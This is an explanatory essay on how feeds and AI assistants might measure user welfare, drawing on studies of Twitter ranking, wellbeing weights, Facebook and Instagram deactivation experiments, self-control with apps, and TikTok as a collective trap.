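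A more radical objection is that people may not have consistent preferences even after their mistakes are removed. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that a diner who reasoned perfectly could still want cake when the cafeteria displayed cake first and fruit when it displayed fruit first. If the user is like this diner, there may be no fact about how long she really wants to scroll, and better information would not produce one.

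### What Twitter users said they wanted

Developers can at least ask people what they want to see, even if the answers may differ from what people would want on ideal reflection. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with the answers of 806 users in the United States (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each person's engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts that the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and reported how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

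The table shows how the engagement-ranked posts differed from the chronological ones.

| Outcome | Difference in SD |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
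| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |

Twitter users see far more posts with the engagement feed than with a chronological feed, so it is a clear success when judged by behaviour. It made readers both happier and angrier, so judging it by mood gives no simple answer. When asked, users only slightly prefer it to a chronological feed, and for political posts they prefer the chronological feed. Critics therefore should not claim that people dislike what engagement ranking shows them in general, since the problem is concentrated in political posts.

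Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. They scored each of the roughly twenty posts a person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The new feed contained less anger and less hostility between political sides than the engagement feed, and made readers happier.

The drawback is that almost all of the fall in partisan content came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' opinions of the other side did not differ significantly from those they reported with the engagement feed.

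Reflection may weaken people's bias towards their own group in some cases but not others. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, while ranking by engagement increased it. But their own results suggest that many people favour their political side deliberately. If so, a system that follows people's reflective preferences would have to respect that bias, unless there were some other reason not to.

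The researchers' simple scoring left many posts tied, and changing how they broke the ties was a partial remedy. When they broke ties against posts that were hostile to the other side, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side. The readers' own ratings of the posts were no lower. But readers had not asked for this rule, and the researchers chose it because they thought less hostility would be better for society.

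The experiment may exaggerate the drawback. It had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Most importantly, Milli and colleagues measured stated preference by asking for a quick "yes" or "no" after each post, which falls far short of calm and informed judgement. Stated preference, like clicks, is a proxy for reflective preference.

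### Weighting wellbeing by people's own trade-offs

A user could approve of every post in her feed and still dislike what the feed does to her life. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, propose a broader measure that combines reports of wellbeing with people's own judgements about what matters. One survey asks how a person is doing on various aspects of life, such as health, stress and friendship. Another asks her to choose between imaginary situations in which she would gain on some aspects and lose on others. Her choices supply the weights:

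change in wellbeing ≈ w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

Each Δ is the change in one aspect, and each w is how much she values a small improvement in that aspect compared with the others.

To estimate such weights, Benjamin and colleagues compiled a list of 136 aspects from philosophy, psychology and economics and surveyed more than 4,600 Americans. A typical question described two options that would differ in a few aspects over the next four years but were otherwise the same. One might offer much less stress and the other a slightly more meaningful life. People said which they preferred and how strongly.

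For choices about people's own lives, the overall wellbeing of the person and her family had the highest weight, at 0.46. Being a good, moral person and living by one's values had a weight of 0.40, having a meaningful life 0.32, avoiding stress 0.25, and avoiding anxiety 0.13. How happy a person feels came 39th among the 108 aspects in the main ranking. A target based on mood alone would therefore miss much of what these people said they wanted.

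Suppose a developer has measured how each of two versions of an assistant changes three aspects of users' lives, in points on a common scale. The changes below are invented, but the weights come from the survey.

| Aspect | Weight | Change with version A | Change with version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from stress | 0.25 | +2 | 0 |
| Freedom from anxiety | 0.13 | +1 | −1 |
| A meaningful life | 0.32 | −1 | +1 |
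| Weighted total | | +0.31 | +0.19 |

Version A scores higher than version B with the average weights. For a user who gives meaning a weight of 0.50 and otherwise agrees with the average, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.37, so B would be better for her. The developer can use each user's own trade-offs and doesn't have to decide whether calm matters more than meaning.

However, estimating personal weights requires many answers from each person. Each participant made only eleven choices about her own life, so Benjamin and colleagues pooled everyone's answers. They say that governments using the method should avoid such pooling. A developer could perhaps estimate personal weights for five or six aspects, but someone would have to pick the aspects, and if those overlapped, the total would count some benefits twice. The weights are also reliable only for small changes, since a user who lost most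 of her friends would probably care more about friendship. And the developer would still have to measure the changes using wellbeing reports, which are very noisy for any one person.

The choices may also not reveal the preferences that people act on. Social status, power over others and having a higher income than other people received the lowest weights, which were negative or close to zero, although much other research suggests that people care a good deal about status. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that participants reported the preferences they would like to have, and see this as a possible advantage because such preferences may be a better guide to welfare than the ones that drive behaviour. But Harsanyi's warning about self-deception applies here, because someone who says she doesn't care about status may just not want to admit that she does.

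### Standards for a role

All these methods try to identify the right set of preferences and satisfy it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong kind of target for a general assistant. In the paper's view, people form preferences from their values and reasons and revise them throughout their lives, so preferences are not basic.

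Informed preferences can deal with some of these changes. If a user stops wanting a product after learning that it is unsafe, an assistant can treat her later preference as the better informed one. But she might also become religious, take up an art or get used to a life with few friends. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that her preferences after such a change need not be better informed than her earlier ones. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that revealed preference is not independent evidence of welfare if an AI helped to create the wants it satisfies. Ruan proposes valuing systems by what they add to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, which again requires someone to decide what counts as flourishing.

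Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an AI to the standards of its role. For narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving homework problems, people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, and a single score can work well. For a general assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant respects the user's values, leaves them room to change without manipulating them, and takes other people's interests into account. It doesn't assume it knows what she wants, or that what she wanted in one context carries over to another.

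This ideal leads to different behaviour when a choice is hard. Suppose a user is deciding whether to take a job abroad or stay near her ageing father. An assistant built on the weighted index would recommend whichever option scored higher. A good assistant, on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, would help her understand both options and remain neutral about which was better, because the two may not be comparable on a single scale.

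Their proposal is closer to current practice than it may sound. When companies train chatbots on human ratings, they often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful. The raters then judge the answer against a standard rather than report what they would personally like to receive. Developers could keep much of this process while making the standards explicit and improving them.

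People also disagree about roles, which weakens the proposal. A feed could be like a newspaper editor, who prints some things readers would rather skip, or like a friend who passes on whatever will amuse them. These roles imply different targets, so the disagreement about welfare partly becomes a disagreement about what a feed is for. Standards are also better for ruling out bad conduct than for choosing among acceptable answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, which it would act on within the limits of its role.

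### Who may choose

On Harsanyi's view, the user herself should choose, since her own considered judgement is the best evidence of her interests. But very few people change their settings, so the default decides for nearly everyone. The developer sets that default. It also controls when the app asks for the user's preferences, how it words the question and, if the app is an assistant, perhaps what she has been thinking about beforehand. A company that earns more when she stays longer has a reason to ask late at night, when she may be less likely to reflect on her answer.

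In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein proposes more active help from "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose products such as cars and appliances. An engine might tell a buyer that a more expensive car would save her money on fuel, or recommend that car while leaving her free to buy another. Sunstein hopes that choice engines could reduce the harm people do to their future selves through ignorance or bias. Because people care about different things, he wants them to keep a great deal of freedom. A choice engine for a feed might detect that the user sets a limit every Sunday and breaks it every Monday, and offer to make the limit harder to override.

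Sunstein warns that self-interested or badly informed designers could use choice engines to exploit the same biases, and that the AI might have biases of its own. Deciding what counts as a bias is also a problem. An engine that treats Monday's scrolling as the mistake and Sunday's limit as the real preference excludes choices made in one setting as evidence of what the person wants. Bernheim and Rangel make this point about an earlier proposal by Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler for policies that steer choices without restricting them. They think such judgements can be reasonable, but they want the people who make them to state them openly and justify them with evidence. If Sugden and his colleagues are right, there may be no real preference to find.

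A government could require companies to offer choice engines, or it could decide for itself what feeds should aim for. It doesn't profit from longer sessions, and it can restrain the whole industry, so no company would lose users to a less scrupulous rival. But a government that set the aim of feeds would also influence what people read about the government. It would also have to write general rules, while the case for personalization depends on differences between people. These objections are much weaker against a rule requiring companies to offer a time limit than against a rule about which posts are good for people.

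Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give the decision to everyone with a stake in it. In their example, most users might enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably object, and a fair procedure might give them a veto. The Democrat who would happily read insults against Republicans raises the same issue, since the insults also affect Republicans. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also bases the principles for AI on what different parties would agree to through a fair process. Full deliberation on every decision would take too much time and effort, so the paper proposes that AI systems use approximations that require less of both.

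Agreement of this kind can set limits on what a feed may do to other people, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether one user should scroll for twenty minutes or an hour, which mainly affects her. For that decision, the developer could reduce its own influence by asking her more than once, at different times of day and with no option preselected. It could follow her answers if they agreed, and otherwise show her the conflicting answers and let her decide. Bernheim and Rangel would rightly object that her decision is only another choice, and no better evidence of her welfare than her earlier answers. But she may be entitled to make it even if the evidence can't show which option is best for her.

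## Why people demand payment to leave Facebook and feel better without it

In the autumn of 2018, four economists asked Facebook users what payment they would need to leave the site for four weeks (their willingness to accept, or WTA), paid some of them to do it, and then asked everyone how they felt. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports that the month off made people feel slightly better, yet those who had taken it still wanted a substantial payment, on average, to take another. Leaving Facebook was therefore an improvement for them if wellbeing is the right measure, but the loss of something valuable if WTA is.

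### The 2018 experiment

Allcott and colleagues recruited people with Facebook ads that promised $30 in gift cards for a study of internet browsing and did not mention leaving Facebook. Participants had to use the site for more than 15 minutes a day, and 2,743 of them got as far as receiving a price offer. They stated their WTA three times, each time in a lottery that rewards honest answers:

- On October 11, they named a price for deactivating their accounts for the next four weeks.
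- Just afterwards, once they knew whether they would be paid for those weeks, they named a price for the four weeks after that (weeks 5 to 8).
- On November 8, two days after the midterm elections, they named a price for weeks 5 to 8 again.

Everyone also had to deactivate their account for 24 hours after the October and November surveys, so that the prices would reflect the value of Facebook and not the nuisance of deactivating.

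About a third of participants were randomly offered $102 to leave Facebook for the first four weeks, and nearly all the others were assigned an offer of $0. The researchers chose $102 because a pilot study suggested that many people would ask for exactly $100. Of the participants, 61% asked for less than $102. Chance determined which of these 1,661 people left: 580 were paid $102 to leave, and 1,081 got no offer and stayed. The other 39% were excluded from the comparison.

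The researchers checked the leavers' profile pages about four times a day and found the accounts switched off 90% of the time. Leavers could still use Facebook Messenger. They gained about an hour a day and said they spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other websites and apps.

| Outcome | Effect of four weeks off |
|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing index | +0.09 SD |
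| Life satisfaction | +0.12 SD |
| Anxiety | −0.10 SD |
| Depression | −0.09 SD |
| Happiness | +0.08 SD |
| Happiness and mood in daily text messages | No significant change |
| News knowledge index | −0.19 SD |
| Political polarization index | −0.16 SD |

These effects are small in everyday terms. Life satisfaction rose by 0.56 points on a scale with a maximum of 21. Leavers spent eight fewer minutes a day on news and, on average, answered 0.14 fewer of ten questions about recent events correctly. Polarization fell mainly because leavers' opinions on political issues moved towards the other party's and they saw less news that favoured their own side. Their feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

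The text messages asked people how they felt at that moment, so they are the study's closest match to Kahneman's measure of experienced utility. Participants answered 92% of them. The estimated effects on mood were positive but too small to distinguish from zero, and they did not grow over the four weeks. Sunstein overlooks these results when he writes that the people who left Facebook were better off in every measured respect. The statistically significant gains come from questions about the past four weeks as a whole, and people's answers to those could include their opinion of having given up Facebook. Allcott and colleagues checked for one version of this problem. About 35% of participants suspected that the researchers wanted to show that Facebook is bad for people, but the estimated effects were no different for them than for the others.

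About 80% of the leavers said that deactivating had been good for them. Several weeks later, they reported using the Facebook app on their phones 22% less than the stayers did, but that figure relies partly on people's own estimates. Among iPhone owners, who could copy the number from their phone's settings, the difference was only 8% and not statistically significant. Nine weeks after the experiment ended, 5% of leavers had deactivated accounts, compared with 2.5% of stayers, so most people who had said the break was good for them had gone back.

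### What the month off did to the price

After weighting the sample to resemble US Facebook users, Allcott and colleagues found a median WTA of $100 for the first four weeks. The mean was $180, counting any answer above $1,000 as $1,000. Multiplying the mean by 172 million US users gives a consumer surplus of $31 billion for four weeks.

To find out how the month off changed people's valuations, the researchers compared the prices that each person named for weeks 5 to 8 in October and in November:

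effect of the month off = change in leavers' price − change in stayers' price

Over the month, the stayers' price rose and the leavers' price fell. Some stayers said they did not want to be off Facebook over Thanksgiving, which they may not have thought of in October. The difference was $14 with answers capped at $170, and $18 with answers capped at $1,000, or about 14% of what the leavers had asked in October. Taking 14% off the total surplus would still leave about $27 billion.

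Sunstein's figure of about $86 for people who had just spent a month off Facebook equals the $100 median price minus 14%. But the $100 is the median for the whole sample, while the 14% is the drop in the average price among people who had asked for less than $102. He also multiplies the $86 by about 250 million users, whereas Allcott and colleagues count 172 million.

The surplus and the wellbeing gain were measured on partly different people. Almost a fifth of participants asked for more than $500, which greatly raises the mean, but nobody who asked for more than $102 took part in the comparison. Facebook might make those people happier, which would explain their high prices. Among those who took part, people who had asked for more did not gain significantly more or less wellbeing than people who had asked for less. This is some evidence that the excluded users would have felt better too,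 but it requires extrapolating from people who wanted $50 or $100 to people who wanted $500.

Economists can also convert the wellbeing gain into money, but income has only a weak link with wellbeing, which makes the sum large and is a reason to distrust it. Among the participants, an extra $10,000 of income was associated with only 0.027 SD more wellbeing. The gain from the month off was therefore equivalent to that associated with about $30,000 more in annual income, or $2,500 for a single month. Taken literally, this implies that the people who left Facebook would pay a lot to stay off it. The weak link also suggests that the $102 payment itself did little to raise their wellbeing.

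### The 2020 election trials

Two much larger trials before the 2020 US presidential election found smaller gains. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, combined people's reports of happiness, depression and anxiety into one index, which covered fewer aspects of wellbeing than the 2018 index.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
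|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Gain in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Where the gain would move the median user | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Freed time that went to other phone apps | About three-quarters | All |
| Group with the clearest gain | People aged 35 and over | Women aged 18 to 24 (0.111 SD) |

The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to leave for six weeks. The rest, the control group, got $25 to leave for only the first week. Because both groups were offered money to leave social media, it was less likely that only one would give the answers it thought the researchers wanted. The final survey asked about the previous four weeks, when the control group was back on social media. The trials therefore measure the effect of five extra weeks away. If one week away has lasting benefits, the control group got them too, and the trials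 understate the full effect of leaving.

The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result is significant on its own (p = 0.016), but Allcott and colleagues tested 61 outcomes in the wider project, and adjusting for that raises the p-value to 0.14, well above their preset threshold of 0.05. They also chose the age and gender groups in the table after making their original plan, so the large gain for young women needs a new trial to confirm it, though it matches a common public worry about Instagram.

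In 2018, people who left Facebook said they had moved from online to offline activities, including watching television alone. In 2020, phone data showed that people who left Instagram spent as much time on their phones as before, but on other apps. The gains in the Instagram trial are therefore relative to using TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps, not to being offline. For feed designers, this suggests that the same number of minutes can feel slightly better or worse depending on what fills them, a difference that measuring time spent would not capture.

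The researchers did not report how much money people would want to stay away after the trials ended, so the trials did not repeat the most puzzling part of the 2018 experiment. The trials also left out the users who would have demanded the most money, because people could join only if they agreed to leave for $25 a week, or $100 for four weeks. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw an invitation completed the study.

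Seven other experiments have kept people off social media for at least a week. Their estimates ranged from 0.02 SD to 0.47 SD, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD. The highest estimate came from a study of only 140 people. Leaving Facebook probably improves how the average user says she feels, but the gain looks smaller in the largest trial than in most others.

### Trials that ask people to cut back

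Few feeds or assistants would recommend that a user leave for a month. A daily limit on use is a more realistic intervention, but the evidence on its effects conflicts.

Four recent experiments found no benefit from limiting social media use, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. The paper, due to appear in *Clinical Psychological Science*, describes an attempt to repeat a 2018 study in which students who limited their use became less lonely. The first three experiments involved 644 iPhone users under 30, who were spending nearly three hours a day on social media. The researchers asked some of them to limit their use, usually to 30 minutes a day, for three weeks. Their wellbeing did not improve compared with that of people who carried on as usual.

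Of the 346 people in the capped groups who sent in later data, only 10% kept to the limit of 30 minutes a day for even one week. In the fourth experiment, with 229 young adults, the researchers raised the cap to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of the capped group still missed the target on all 21 days, and only two people met it every day. The capped group's use did not differ significantly from the control group's, so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit from using social media less.

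Other trials have been more encouraging. Cramer, writing for Iowa State University, describes a two-week trial in which 230 students either kept to 30 minutes of social media a day or used it as usual. Wellbeing improved significantly in the group that limited and monitored its use. Dolan (2026), in *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*, reports a benefit among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. The evidence is mixed on whether people who already feel bad gain more. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, leaving helped people more if they were less happy at the start and saw less of others offline. But the much larger 2020 trials found no significant difference in effect between people who started out feeling better and worse.

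The failed caps are also evidence, though ambiguous, about what people want. Participants may have wanted to cut back and found they couldn't, or they may never have wanted to. The researchers chose the cap, so exceeding it doesn't show that a participant broke her own plan.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Sunstein offers several explanations for why people would still demand money to stay off Facebook after a happier month without it. Adding the possibility that users cannot control their use gives four main explanations, each of which makes a prediction about the price someone would name after that month. A fifth, that people stay because others do, needs a different kind of experiment.

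| Explanation | Price after a month off | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| People use Facebook more than they want to | Falls sharply if the price came from a habit that a month can break | The prices the same people put on a time limit and on leaving completely |
| People wrongly expect to feel worse without it | Falls to match what they have learned | Whether reminding leavers how they felt lowers their price |
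| People stick to a number they have already seen or named | Stays close to that number, however the month went | Prices from leavers who have not seen or named one before |
| Facebook gives them things that wellbeing surveys miss | Stays high, and could rise if they notice what they lost | Whether the price falls when people get news or contact another way |

The price people demanded to leave Facebook fell by 14% after a month without it, which rules out only the most extreme versions of these explanations. The price should have dropped close to zero if it came entirely from a habit that a month can break or a mistake that a month can correct, and it should not have dropped at all if nobody had learned anything. We need other evidence to tell how large each effect is.

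### How much self-control can explain

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured self-control directly. In spring 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

In one part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using these apps less now therefore makes people use them less later, as happens with habits.

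In the other part, people could set their own daily limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not immediately override a limit once they reached it. The researchers did not reward people for setting limits, but 89% set limits tight enough to matter, and use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. Someone who pays to limit her own use expects to use the apps more than she wants to. This answers the question that the failed caps left open, at least for these participants, because they chose their own limits and software enforced them.

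The researchers then put these results into a model in which temptation makes using an app more appealing now, and using it today makes using it tomorrow more appealing. They estimated that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. Temptation directly accounts for 22 of those minutes, the amount that the limits removed, and habit accounts for the rest.

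Losing 48 minutes a day to temptation sounds serious, but its estimated cost in money is small. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, put it at $4.62 per person over three weeks. A rough calculation shows why. Payments of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day. If the response to payment is proportional, cutting it by 22 minutes would take about $1 an hour, so temptation makes the apps seem about $1 an hour better than they are. Her first unwanted minute is worth almost as much to her as what she would otherwise be doing. Her last is worth $1 an hour less. The average loss is therefore about 50 cents an hour:

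loss over three weeks ≈ $0.50 × 22/60 hours × 21 days ≈ $3.85

This estimate leaves out the effects of habit but is close to the researchers' own. A loss of $4.62 over three weeks is about $6 over four weeks, for all six kinds of app combined. The median price people demanded to leave just Facebook was $100. Across 254 million American social media users, the loss comes to $20.3 billion a year, but the brief cites estimates of $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year for the consumer surplus from a single platform.

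Overuse of this size cannot make a price of $100 a mistake. A user who knows that she scrolls too much should already have lowered her price to account for it. Most people seem to know this about themselves, since participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 4%.

The two results are also compatible because a user can value the first few minutes of use but not the last hour. She could pay $4.20 to give up the hour she doesn't want and still refuse $50 to leave Facebook entirely, because she would also lose the five minutes she values most.

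The estimate of the loss could be too low. The experiment took place before short videos spread across most platforms. The estimate is also an average, and for 13% of participants, self-control problems accounted for more than 100 minutes of use a day. Finally, it values each unwanted minute by how people respond to payments, so it would miss harm that they do not recognize. The wellbeing results give this last point some support. People paid to cut back scored 0.09 SD higher on a wellbeing index, about the same gain as for people who left Facebook entirely in 2018. But the gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, with no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Among people who could set limits, wellbeing rose by a statistically insignificant 0.04 SD.

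### Whether people forecast wrongly

A user who has never spent a month without Facebook has to guess what that would be like and may guess wrong. Allcott and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people predicted that 20 minutes on Facebook would improve their mood, but it made them feel worse.

The 2018 design isolates this kind of mistake well. When the leavers named their October price for weeks 5 to 8, they already knew they would spend the first four weeks off Facebook, so they could allow for any change in their habits that they expected. The drop of $14 to $18 in their price by November therefore measures only the effect of what they learned during the month and had not foreseen. The researchers conclude that conventional estimates of consumer surplus are too high, but not by much.

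Participants' opinions suggest that leavers learned both that time off Facebook was good for them and that they missed it. At the start, two-thirds of participants agreed at least somewhat that people who spent less time on Facebook would soon realize that they didn't miss it. Leavers ended up agreeing with this slightly less than stayers did. If people had simply exaggerated how much they would miss Facebook, a month away should have made them agree more. Leavers were also more likely than stayers to say that their time off had been good for them, although they were judging four weeks and the stayers only 24 hours.

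Sunstein suggests that the improvement may have been too small and too unexpected for people to remember it or connect it with leaving. An effect of 0.09 SD would be hard for a person to notice among ordinary ups and downs. On this view, the leavers named a high price because they still didn't know that they had felt better. But most of them said that the break was good for them.

A repeat of the experiment could test his suggestion cheaply. Before asking for the final price, the researchers could show half of the people who left Facebook their own wellbeing answers from before and during the month, along with the average result. If the price fell sharply for that half, not knowing how leaving affected wellbeing would explain much of the gap. If the price hardly changed, people would be choosing Facebook despite knowing the results, and a developer would have much less reason to overrule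 them on the grounds that they would feel better without it.

### How firm the prices are

Prices and wellbeing scores could both be poor measurements, and the 2018 data give clear reason to doubt the prices. As soon as the leavers learned that they would receive $102 for the first four weeks, before they had spent a day of the month away, they asked for much more for weeks 5 to 8 than they had just asked for weeks 1 to 4. The stayers did not. Some of the leavers explained that eight weeks in a row would be much harder to arrange than four, but their comments also suggested that the $102 figure had influenced them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Allcott and colleagues draw no conclusion about welfare from the jump.

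Anchoring could bias the measured fall in either direction. If the influence of the $102 wore off during the month, that caused some of the fall, and what people learned from being away lowered their price by less than 14%. Sunstein thinks leavers may instead have started from the price they had named before and adjusted it downwards. People often adjust too little from an anchor, so in that case what they learned may warrant a fall of more than 14%.

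Prices for leaving Facebook also vary between studies. The medians from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' real offers were less than half the figure in the 2018 experiment. One reason may be that their participants did not fully expect to have to leave. Allcott and colleagues note that only one of the ten people randomly selected to carry out their choice in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study let the researchers check. In the 2018 experiment, everyone had to switch off their account for 24 hours before naming a first price, and they knew the researchers would check.

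Anchoring can explain why the price is hard to pin down, but not why it is far above zero in every study that used real offers. People who asked for more than $102 and then drew the $102 offer missed out on that money. A better experiment would first measure some leavers' price after their month off, using randomly chosen take-it-or-leave-it offers. If those people accepted $10, anchoring would explain most of the higher prices people had asked for.

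### What wellbeing surveys leave out

The last explanation is that both measurements are correct. Facebook may make people slightly less happy and still be worth having, because it gives them things they value for reasons other than happiness. The Cornell students whom Benjamin and colleagues surveyed would often trade some happiness for income, a sense of purpose or family. Sunstein imagines a Facebook user who says she is a little sadder and more anxious, but thinks that staying connected with people she cares about is worth it.

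News is the clearest loss in the 2018 data. Leavers followed politics less, knew less about it, and did not turn to other sources instead. They were also more likely than stayers to agree that Facebook helps people follow the news. However, getting 0.14 fewer answers right out of ten is a small loss, and few people would pay $90 a month to avoid it. If losing news explained the price, people who relied on Facebook for news should have asked for more than those who didn't, but the published results do not include that comparison.

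Losing contact with people is a more plausible reason for demanding a high price, but the evidence is mixed. Leavers spent more time with friends and family, and the overall index of social interaction did not change significantly. They also still had Messenger, so the price does not include the value of private messages. But they lost contact with their wider circle. One participant, a self-described introvert, told the researchers of feeling "very cut off from people that I like". Others missed posting about family birthdays or taking part in online groups. A question about how often someone felt happy or anxious would barely detect such losses, and the study's measure of loneliness did not clearly detect them either.

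This explanation is also hard to disprove, because some good that the survey missed could account for any gap between price and wellbeing. Researchers could test it by offering to pay some users to give up only the main feed and others to give up only groups and events, and asking each user for a price. If people valued contact, they should ask for far more to lose groups and events than to lose the feed. If they asked for the same amount either way, the price would look more like an arbitrary round number or a protest than a valuation.

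On present evidence, mistakes about how life without Facebook feels do not explain most of the high price people demand to leave. The cost of overuse is about $6 over four weeks, and what people learned from their month away accounts for another $14 to $18. Together, these explain only about a quarter of a $100 price. The rest could reflect anchoring, benefits the surveys missed, or people wanting to stay because others use it, but the 2018 data cannot show how much each contributes. The high price is also compatible with the finding that people feel better without Facebook. A user could value it at $75 a month because of her friends and still be slightly more anxious than she would be without it.

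A personalized feed could be designed to preserve what a user would demand money to give up, while reducing the use she would pay to limit. Some people who had left Facebook made roughly this change when they came back. In interviews, they described skipping the news feed and looking only at their groups, or deleting the app from their phones and using Facebook only on a computer.

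## Why people would pay for everyone to leave TikTok

In the Facebook experiments, people left the site while their friends stayed. The prices they named could therefore reflect how much they liked Facebook, how much they disliked being absent while others stayed, or both. To separate the two, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram on their own, and then how much they would value everyone at their university leaving together. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to leave on their own for four weeks, but would have paid $24 for everyone, themselves included, to leave.

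A product like this is a collective trap. People use it because others do, though many of them would prefer that nobody had it.

### How everyone can lose from an app they all choose

Imagine eleven students with identical tastes who live in the same hall. A new app is worth $20 a month to each of them if nobody else in the hall uses it. Each additional user takes $3 off that value, because the app fills up with parties and holidays that make her own life look dull. A student who stays off the app loses $6 for each user, because the others make plans there without her. If n other students use the app:

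value of using it = 20 − 3n

value of staying off it = −6n

| Other students on the app | She uses it | She stays off it | Payment she needs to leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| 5 | $5 | −$30 | $35 |
| 10 | −$10 | −$60 | $50 |

Each student is better off using the app whatever the others do, so all eleven use it, and each ends up $10 a month worse off than if it did not exist. An economist who measured willingness to accept (WTA) in the usual way would ask each student how much she would need to be paid to quit the app while the others stayed. Each would answer $50, and the economist would report a consumer surplus of $550 a month, even though the students are together $110 a month worse off than they would be in a hall where nobody had the app.

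The students answer honestly when they say $50, but that amount measures how much each prefers using the app to being the only student who doesn't. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. These students aren't impulsive or wrong about how they would feel, so better self-control or forecasts would not help them.

### The three offers

Bursztyn and colleagues recruited their participants in the summer of 2023 through College Pulse, a company that surveys students. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each user answered three sets of questions about a four-week break, choosing repeatedly between the break and keeping her account until the researchers had narrowed her price down to a $20 range:

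- What would she need to be paid to leave if no other student left?
- What would she need to be paid to leave if the researchers had also offered every other participating student at her university money to leave?
- If she could decide for all the participating students, including herself, would she have everyone leave or everyone stay?

For the third question, she first chose whether everyone should leave or stay, with no money involved. If she wanted everyone to leave, the researchers then offered her up to $200 to let everyone stay. Turning down $40, for example, meant that a month without the app on campus was worth at least $40 to her. "Paying" for everyone to leave meant giving up a possible payment rather than spending her own money.

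The first offer was easy to believe because other researchers had already paid people to leave social media. The collective offers were harder to believe, so the researchers said they would carry out one of them at any university where they recruited more than two-thirds of the students, and that they expected 90% of students to comply. They also said College Pulse had more than 650,000 students on its panel. If they carried out the third offer, one randomly chosen student's answers would decide for everyone.

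That student could not send the others away and keep the app for herself, because if she went back to it, the break would end for everyone and she would lose any payment. This rule matters because each student in the invented hall would be best off as the only user. The other students would receive just enough money to make up for leaving, so concern for them gave a participant no reason to vote against a break.

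### What the students wanted

The table shows average prices. A positive figure is what users wanted to be paid, and a negative figure is what they would have paid to make the break happen. Bursztyn and colleagues included map apps, such as Google Maps, for comparison.

| | TikTok | Instagram | Map apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Leaving when others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
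| Everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Users who would choose for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% | 26% |

Some sources give figures from an early draft of the study. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of that draft, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, reports that users would have to be paid $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if no one else left, but would pay $28 and $10 for everyone to leave. It also reports that 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users are worse off because the app exists. Sunstein still uses the early dollar figures, which the researchers later revised to those in the table. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief based on the published article, repeats the revised figures.

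The revision matters most for Instagram. Individual answers varied so much that the average of −$6 has a margin of error of about $14. The average user might therefore be a little better off because Instagram exists, or she might be worse off. The median Instagram user would have wanted to be paid about $10 for everyone to leave. TikTok's average of −$24 is clearly below zero.

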